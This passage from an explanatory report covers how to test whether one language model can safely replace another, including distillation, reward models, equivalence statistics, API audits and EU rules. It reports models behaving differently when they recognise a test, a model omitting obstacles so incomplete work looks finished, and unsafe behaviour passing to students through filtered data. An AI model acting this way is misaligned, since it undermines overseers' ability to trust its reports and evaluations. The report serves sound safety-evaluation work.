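| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models for three animal preferences. Tang and colleagues used small models without chat training, so it is still uncertain how strong transfer is between large models of different origins. The risk is clearest when the student and teacher share a base model.

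Capability scores are also a poor guide to safety behaviour. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models learned from the filtered records of an unsafe teacher agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 points, but MMLU accuracy fell only from 68.4% to 65.7%, accuracy on easy science questions stayed at 82.3%, and accuracy on school mathematics rose from 70.4% to 73.2%. Part of the rise in unsafe behaviour was not specific to the teacher's trait. In a more realistic setting, unsafe behaviour rose by 20.0 points compared with a matched control, and results varied widely between training runs.

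A student model's unsafe behaviour doesn't always increase steadily with its teacher's. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Llama-2 students stayed safe until the teacher was severely compromised and then picked up much of its unsafe behaviour.

The effect also appears in representations, but similar changes there can accompany very different preferences, which could mislead an analyst. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. The shift was similar whether the teacher loved or hated the trait. Yet students of teachers that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it.

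### Conflicting values and reward models

Two models can both be honest and kind when tested on each quality separately, yet choose differently when honesty would hurt someone. To compare models' priorities, researchers need requests in which two values conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 such requests for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They tested twelve of the most capable models of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found significant disagreement on over 70,000 requests. Many of these exposed contradictions or gaps in the written principles developers use to guide training, so some disagreements may reflect unclear instructions more than settled differences in values. The researchers also did not match the models by benchmark score.

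Small differences in values can grow when developers use one model to train another. For example, developers train a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. They usually test the reward model by measuring how often it gives the higher score to the response that people prefer from a pair.

Suppose reward models P and Q are both right on 98% of pairs. P's errors are all on pairs of responses with nearly equal quality. Q gives its highest scores to a kind of bad response that makes up 1% of all responses. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, and Q gets those wrong. If a language model writes 100 responses and the one with the highest score is kept, the response chosen with P is always close to the best. With Q, the chosen response is bad whenever at least one of the 100 is of that kind, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

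In experiments with an artificial "true" reward, Wen, Lou and colleagues found that reward model accuracy was only weakly related to how well the resulting language models performed, though more accurate reward models tended to produce better ones (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024). Language models trained with reward models of similar accuracy could perform quite differently. Someone replacing a reward model should therefore compare the responses the old and new models favour after optimisation, as well as their accuracy on ordinary pairs.

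### When a model recognises a test

Safety comparisons assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. That assumption fails if the model recognises the test and responds differently. Training may have made the model more careful with requests that look artificial, so this can happen without any intention to deceive.

Suppose a model never misbehaves on requests it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share r of the test requests, and misbehaves on a share b of the requests it treats as real, then

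measured rate of misbehaviour = (1 − r) × b.

A reference model with r = 20% and b = 5% has a measured rate of 4%. A candidate with r = 80% and b = 20% also has a measured rate of 4%, but would misbehave four times as often in real use. Conversely, if both models misbehave on 10% of real requests, the same recognition rates give measured rates of 8% and 2%, so the candidate looks safer than the reference when it isn't. Adding more test items of the same kind doesn't help, because the problem is not sampling error.

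By 2025, models could recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. A model's ability to recognise a test when asked doesn't show that recognition changes its behaviour.

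In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored about the same on most alignment tests, and that the newer model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, which could lead a user to mistake incomplete work for finished work. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the behaviour also depends on the product built around the model.

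The system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Its similar scores are therefore weaker evidence that the two models behave similarly in use than they would be if both recognised tests equally often. Test recognition does not explain the omissions as easily, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would be expected to show fewer of them.

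Misbehaviour can also depend on cues that a standard test lacks. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models passed the usual evaluations after attempts to remove emergent misalignment, but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. A tester can look for such differences by taking requests from real use, varying the details that might reveal a test, and checking whether either model's behaviour changes. The tester needs to use the same variations for both models, since a cue that affects only the candidate is a difference between them.

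## Setting margins and running a full equivalence test

To show that one model can replace another, a tester has to state what the replacement is for and how much difference that use can tolerate. The equivalence margin is the largest difference that will still count as no difference, and the tester fixes it before seeing any results. A full test has six steps:

1. Name the claim and the intended use.
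2. Fix the input populations, such as ordinary requests, dangerous requests and each language the model will serve.
3. Measure the noise floor, which is the difference that appears when the tester compares the reference model with itself.
4. Set a margin for each property that matters.
5. Add pairs of models with known differences, to check that the tests detect them.
6. Write down the rule for accepting the candidate, and only then run the tests.

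The equivalence claim determines what to measure. Accuracy is enough if only correct answers matter, but applying the reference model's earlier test results to the other model also requires a low flip rate and separate tests of safety behaviour. Each population of inputs needs its own result, because a serious loss on rare inputs hardly changes an overall average. Ten rewordings of one request provide less evidence than ten unrelated requests, so the tester has to treat the rewordings as a group when calculating uncertainty.

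### The noise floor

A model's answers can change even when its weights stay the same. Computers round the result of every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a change of hardware or software can change the order of the additions. As with compression, these small differences can change the output when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured how often an 8-billion-weight Llama model's answers flipped between correct and incorrect when its weights stayed the same. Running the model a second time flipped 1.3% of the 25,282 benchmark items. Using one graphics card instead of eight flipped 2.4%, older hardware 2.7%, and different serving software 2.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points each time. A test with a 1% flip margin would therefore have rejected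 a second run of the same model, and a 2% margin would have rejected the same weights on other hardware.

Kübler and colleagues conclude that fixed limits on flips are unsound. One 8-bit copy of the model flipped 8.7% of items with no detectable loss of accuracy, while a version that ran its attention calculations at 8 bits flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points. Their objection is convincing if the tester claims only that the copy is no worse. But if the claim is that earlier tests of the original still apply to the copy, flips are the relevant measure, and the tester needs a limit on them above the noise floor.

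When the candidate is an independently trained network, a second useful baseline is the difference between the reference model and copies of it trained from other random seeds. Retraining alone would produce this much difference, but a difference of that size isn't automatically acceptable. For example, the BERT copies of McCoy and colleagues had almost equal scores but performed very differently on diagnostic sentences.

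Compression can involve chance too, because the result of GPTQ or AWQ depends on the sample text. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applied both methods to four models, using five samples from the same collection of text, and tested the compressed copies on two benchmarks. Changing only the sample reversed which method scored higher in 5 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark. A good result for one copy is limited evidence about another copy made by the same method, so the tester should use the exact copy that will be deployed.

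The serving software and the scoring rules are also part of the test. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model lost 39 points. The cause was apparently a bug in the serving software, since a spot check with other software found a much smaller loss. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's responses, the model's measured accuracy on school mathematics rose from 23% to 57%.

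### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Most statistical comparisons assume that two models are equally accurate and look for evidence against this. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the flips, which are the questions that one model answers correctly and the other doesn't. If the models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so a large enough imbalance between gains and losses is evidence that their accuracies differ.

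A small imbalance, however, may only mean the test had too few items. Suppose a compressed copy loses 6 of 100 items and gains 2. Eight flips of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 29% of the time, so the copy's 4-point drop is not significant. The data are also compatible with a true loss of more than 8 points. If a developer counts "no significant difference" as a pass, testing on fewer items makes a pass more likely.

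Singh found that most published evaluations of compressed models can't settle the matter either way. The study compared copies with their originals on 1,707 combinations of model and task:

| Source of the copies | Equivalent within 2 points | Detectably different | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community copies of models from 2023 | 4.9% | 26.5% | 69.2% |
| One vendor's newer copies | 17.2% | 6.1% | 77.7% |

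The rows add up to slightly more than 100% because a difference can be both detectable and smaller than the margin. For example, one 8-bit version of the 70-billion-weight Llama model lost 0.29 points, with a standard error of 0.14. This loss is significant by the pooled test of Kübler and colleagues, but its plausible range, about 0.1 to 0.5 points, is well within a one-point margin.

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, or nearly so. None stated a margin in advance, and none came with the item-by-item results needed to check the claim. Of the 11 claims with enough information to assess, 10 had enough items for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula. Small samples were therefore a less common problem than the failure to state a margin.

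### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the models differ by at least the margin m, and the tester needs evidence to reject that assumption. The usual method consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level:

- the first tries to reject the possibility that the candidate is worse by m or more
- the second tries to reject the possibility that it is better by m or more

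The candidate passes if the data reject both null hypotheses, which is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −m and +m. If the test is too small, the interval is too wide to fit and the candidate fails, so a lack of evidence now counts against the claim.

A non-inferiority test uses only the first of the two tests, so the candidate can pass no matter how much better it scores. This suits a buyer who welcomes improvements. When a higher score could mean more danger, as on a test of knowledge about biological weapons, the tester would instead require evidence that the candidate's score is not higher by m or more.

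When both models answer the same n items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√((d − Δ²)/n) ≈ √(d/n),

where d is the flip rate and Δ is the change in accuracy. The required number of items therefore depends on how often the models disagree, not on how hard the benchmark is. For two equally accurate models to have an 80% chance of passing both tests, the tester needs about

n = (2.93/m)² × d.

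Singh found a typical flip rate of 14% on MMLU. At that rate, a test with a margin of 2 points needs about 3,000 items, and halving the margin quadruples that number. Singh's tables list 2,164 items for the 2-point margin, but that many gives only about a 60% chance of passing both tests, because the 80% stated in the study applies to each test separately.

### A worked illustration

In an invented example, a company wants to replace a language model with a compressed copy and tests both on 5,000 items. The copy gets 208 items wrong that the original got right, and 193 right that the original got wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 0.3 percentage points lower, while 8.0% of the items flip.

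The standard error is √(0.08/5,000), or 0.4 points. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side:

−0.3 ± 1.645 × 0.4 = about −1.0 to +0.4 points.

| Property | Margin set in advance | Result | 90% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.1 points either way | −0.3 points | −1.0 to +0.4 | pass |
| Correctness flips | at most 2% | 8.0% | 7.4% to 8.7% | fail |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | at most 1 point lower | no data | | undecided |

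The copy passes with an accuracy margin of just over one point but would fail with a margin of half a point. With this flip rate and number of items, even a copy exactly as accurate as the original would pass a one-point margin only about 61% of the time. If the copy really is 0.3 points worse, the company needs about 10,000 items for an 80% chance of passing.

The flip result is well above the noise floor that Kübler and colleagues measured, so hardware changes are unlikely to explain it. The 2% limit may be too strict for this company, since the same weights can exceed it after a move to other hardware, but the copy would also fail a 5% limit.

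The 5,000 items contain no dangerous requests, so they don't directly test refusals. Refusals are worth testing separately because some of Kadadekar's compressed copies refused far less often than their originals without writing worse text. A non-inferiority test with a one-point margin would need about 1,900 dangerous requests, assuming that 3% of refusal decisions flip and the true refusal rates are equal.

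### Choosing margins and checking the tests

A margin should be based on the consequences of a difference in accuracy. If a company's service answers 100,000 questions a day, a margin of one percentage point allows up to 1,000 more wrong answers a day. The company can decide whether that is acceptable before it knows the candidate model's score. If it sets the margin afterwards, it can choose one just large enough for the candidate to pass.

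Comparing the reference with models known to differ from it shows whether the margin is too wide or the test too weak. These might include an older version of the model, a smaller model from the same family, or a copy deliberately trained to refuse less often. If they pass as equivalent to the reference, the test can't support a claim that the candidate is equivalent.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), for example, compared several designs for the router, the component that chooses which parts of a model process each token. At a margin of 0.02 in the model's loss, 5 of the 10 pairs of designs were equivalent, and at 0.03 and 0.05 all 10 were. As a control, the study included a different type of router, whose loss was 0.033 lower than the best of the others (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041).

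The control confirms that the measurement can detect a difference of this size. It also indicates that a margin of 0.05 is too wide, because the control's whole interval lies within it, so the control would pass as equivalent to the design it was meant to differ from. At 0.03 the control fails the equivalence test, as it should.

The decision rule must also define how to combine the test results. If the candidate must pass every test, the chance of wrongly accepting one that exceeds a margin stays at 5% or less, however many tests there are. But good candidates fail more often. A truly equivalent candidate that passes each of five independent tests 80% of the time passes all five only 33% of the time. If passing any one test is enough, wrong acceptances become more common with every test added.

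Some results will be undecided because the interval is partly inside the margin and partly outside. The rule can allow testing on more items in that case, but it has to set the number of additional rounds and adjust the error rate in advance. A tester who keeps adding items until a candidate passes will eventually accept some candidates that should fail.

### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

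Many users reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which returns text without revealing the weights that produced it. A provider could save money by serving a compressed copy or a cheaper model under the same name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this:

1. Send the same 20 to 25 prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collect about ten responses per prompt from each.
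2. Score the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
3. Add the average similarity among the trusted responses to the average among the API's responses, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two groups.
4. Find how large this number gets when both groups come from the trusted model, and flag the API if its number is unusually large.

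The number in step 3 estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose the response is a single letter, and the trusted model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the API gives each letter 50% of the time. The distance is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18, and it would be zero if the two sources were identical.

The distance can also be zero when the sources differ. If the trusted model answers AA or BB with equal probability, and the API answers AB or BA with equal probability, each letter is equally common at each position in both, so the test can't tell them apart. In simulations, the test still detected compressed and watermarked copies with a median probability of 77%, though it was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

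In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its responses differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions' responses, since both are normal ways to run the model. They flagged 11 endpoints. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The test starts by assuming that the two models are equal, so an API that passes has not been shown to serve the right model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to unofficial "shadow" APIs and warns against treating a pass as certification. To support equivalence, an auditor would have to set a maximum distance in advance and show that the upper confidence limit is below it.

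Providers could also substitute another model on only some requests. To account for this, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed comparing each API response with many responses generated locally. If the API and local responses come from the same model, the API response is equally likely to take any rank among them.

Even honest providers serve the same model with different settings and hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) included this variation in the noise floor by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and setting the threshold so that each would pass at least 95% of the time. With these thresholds, versions of the two earlier tests had no power to detect a provider that substituted another model on 10% of 200 requests.

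The new method first adjusts for changes that affect all the responses, by finding the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) that best fits the whole batch. It then scores each response by

z = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance),

where a token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it, and the sums run over the tokens of the response. The method counts responses with z above 3 and flags the API if there are too many.

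Across 26 endpoints that the study classed as honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, the method detected the other model at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It failed completely in one realistic case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model served from the developer's own platform, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. The method needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to audit closed models.

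### Proving that two networks' outputs stay close

Sampling always leaves some inputs untested. Formal verification tries instead to prove a statement about every input in a chosen region. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, consider two such statements:

- ε-equivalence: at every input in the region, the two networks' outputs differ by less than ε.
- Top-1 equivalence: at every input in the region, the two networks rank the same label first.

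Networks A and B are ε-equivalent on the four XOR items for any positive ε, but they are not ε-equivalent on the full square of inputs between 0 and 1 for any ε up to 1, because at (½, ½) one outputs 0 and the other outputs 1. A verifier that covers the whole square must either find a counterexample like this one or leave ε-equivalence unproved for these values of ε.

At each layer, the verifier calculates a range that contains every possible activation. It can do this for each network separately and subtract the final ranges, but this ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. Suppose one network computes x and its compressed copy computes 1.01x, for x between 0 and 10. Their separate ranges are 0 to 10 and 0 to 10.1, so the outputs could appear to differ by as much as 10.1. If the verifier tracks the difference itself, 0.01x, it finds a limit of 0.1.

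Differential verification therefore works best for a pruned or slightly retrained copy, whose weights are close to the original's. For pruned networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, Teuber and colleagues' tool was typically more than 300 times faster than a leading general verifier. Tracking differences did not help with Top-1 equivalence. Teuber and colleagues proposed a related property, based on the networks' confidence, that is easier to prove over large regions.

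Both kinds of equivalence are hard to prove in general. Teuber and colleagues showed that Top-1 equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, as was already known for ε-equivalence. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but no known method can rule out counterexamples in every case in polynomial time.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the practical limit for formal verifiers at roughly ten million weights. Beyond that, they run out of time or calculate ranges too wide to be useful. The estimate comes from a survey about hidden behaviours, not equivalence. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies methods for spreading large models over many processors, which may raise the limit. However, a language model with 27 billion weights is about 2,700 times over the ten-million limit.

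The number of possible inputs is also an obstacle. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹ possible ten-token texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to try them all in the worst case. A practical proof therefore needs a restricted set of inputs whose structure the verifier can use. Transformers also depend on attention, which Teuber and colleagues' tool for ReLU networks does not cover.

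*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) illustrates how narrow current proofs are. At the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it verified that a system closes quotation marks correctly on a declared set of prompts, but it found a counterexample outside that set. It verified a specially constructed version, not the original model's own mechanism. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real hardware rounds, and rounding alone can change a model's answers.

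Probabilistic certificates do not require a proof about every input. According to *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026), *SimCert* (2026) provides certificates of similar behaviour for quantised and pruned networks. For large language models, testers still have to rely mainly on sampling and targeted searches.

### The European Union's rule for "similarly safe" models

Regulators face the same decision when a developer releases a new version of a model that has already been assessed. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, has a rule for this in Appendix 2 of its safety chapter. The chapter covers models with systemic risk, whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Developers who sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

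The rule applies to one risk at a time, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, or loss of human control. The developer first needs a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the code's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
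- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- Its scores on relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
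- There are no known differences in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

Matching benchmark scores are thus only one of several requirements. The developer must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

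Under the rule, the developer no longer has to arrange independent external evaluations for the risk in question or give outside evaluators free access for that risk after release. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer can skip the six-monthly updates to that report. If all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework. It must still monitor the model, report serious incidents, and justify its use of the rule to the AI Office.

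The case for the rule is mainly practical. A developer may release many versions that differ only in precision, speed or minor training, and under the code, 20 working days is an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Repeating the full process for each version would occupy evaluators who could be examining models with new capabilities. The code's principle of proportionality also means developers need not repeat assessments that are still valid.

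The main objection is that the conditions are weakest where similar models are most likely to differ. The benchmark condition tests for higher scores, which makes sense for dangerous knowledge but can miss a model that has lost some of its refusals, because its knowledge may be exactly the same. The third condition covers tendencies and safeguards, but only known differences in them. The developer decides what to look for, and the rule removes the external evaluators who might find other differences, such as a compressed copy that refuses less or narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour elsewhere.

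The code also gives no figure for a negligible error or a sufficient safety margin. Suppose that, on a 200-question benchmark, a new model correctly answers 12 questions that the reference model missed, and misses 8 that the reference model got right. Its score is 2 points higher, which is not statistically significant, but the upper 95% limit on the increase is nearly 6 points. A developer who looks only for a significant difference would let the new model qualify, while one who applies a non-inferiority test in the direction of safety might need a larger benchmark. The requirement for a safety margin favours the non-inferiority test, but the code doesn't prescribe any test.

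Small changes could also accumulate. Appendix 2 isn't explicit about whether a model that qualified under the rule can later serve as the reference for another. If it can, ten successive gains of half a point, each seemingly negligible, could add up to 5 points. Comparing each version with the last fully assessed model would prevent this.

The rule is easier to defend for a compressed copy with item-by-item results and its own refusal tests than for a fine-tuned model with similar benchmark scores. Developers could keep most of the savings and answer much of the objection by setting a margin for each relevant tendency and safeguard, testing whether the models' difference falls within it, and giving the item-by-item results to the AI Office.
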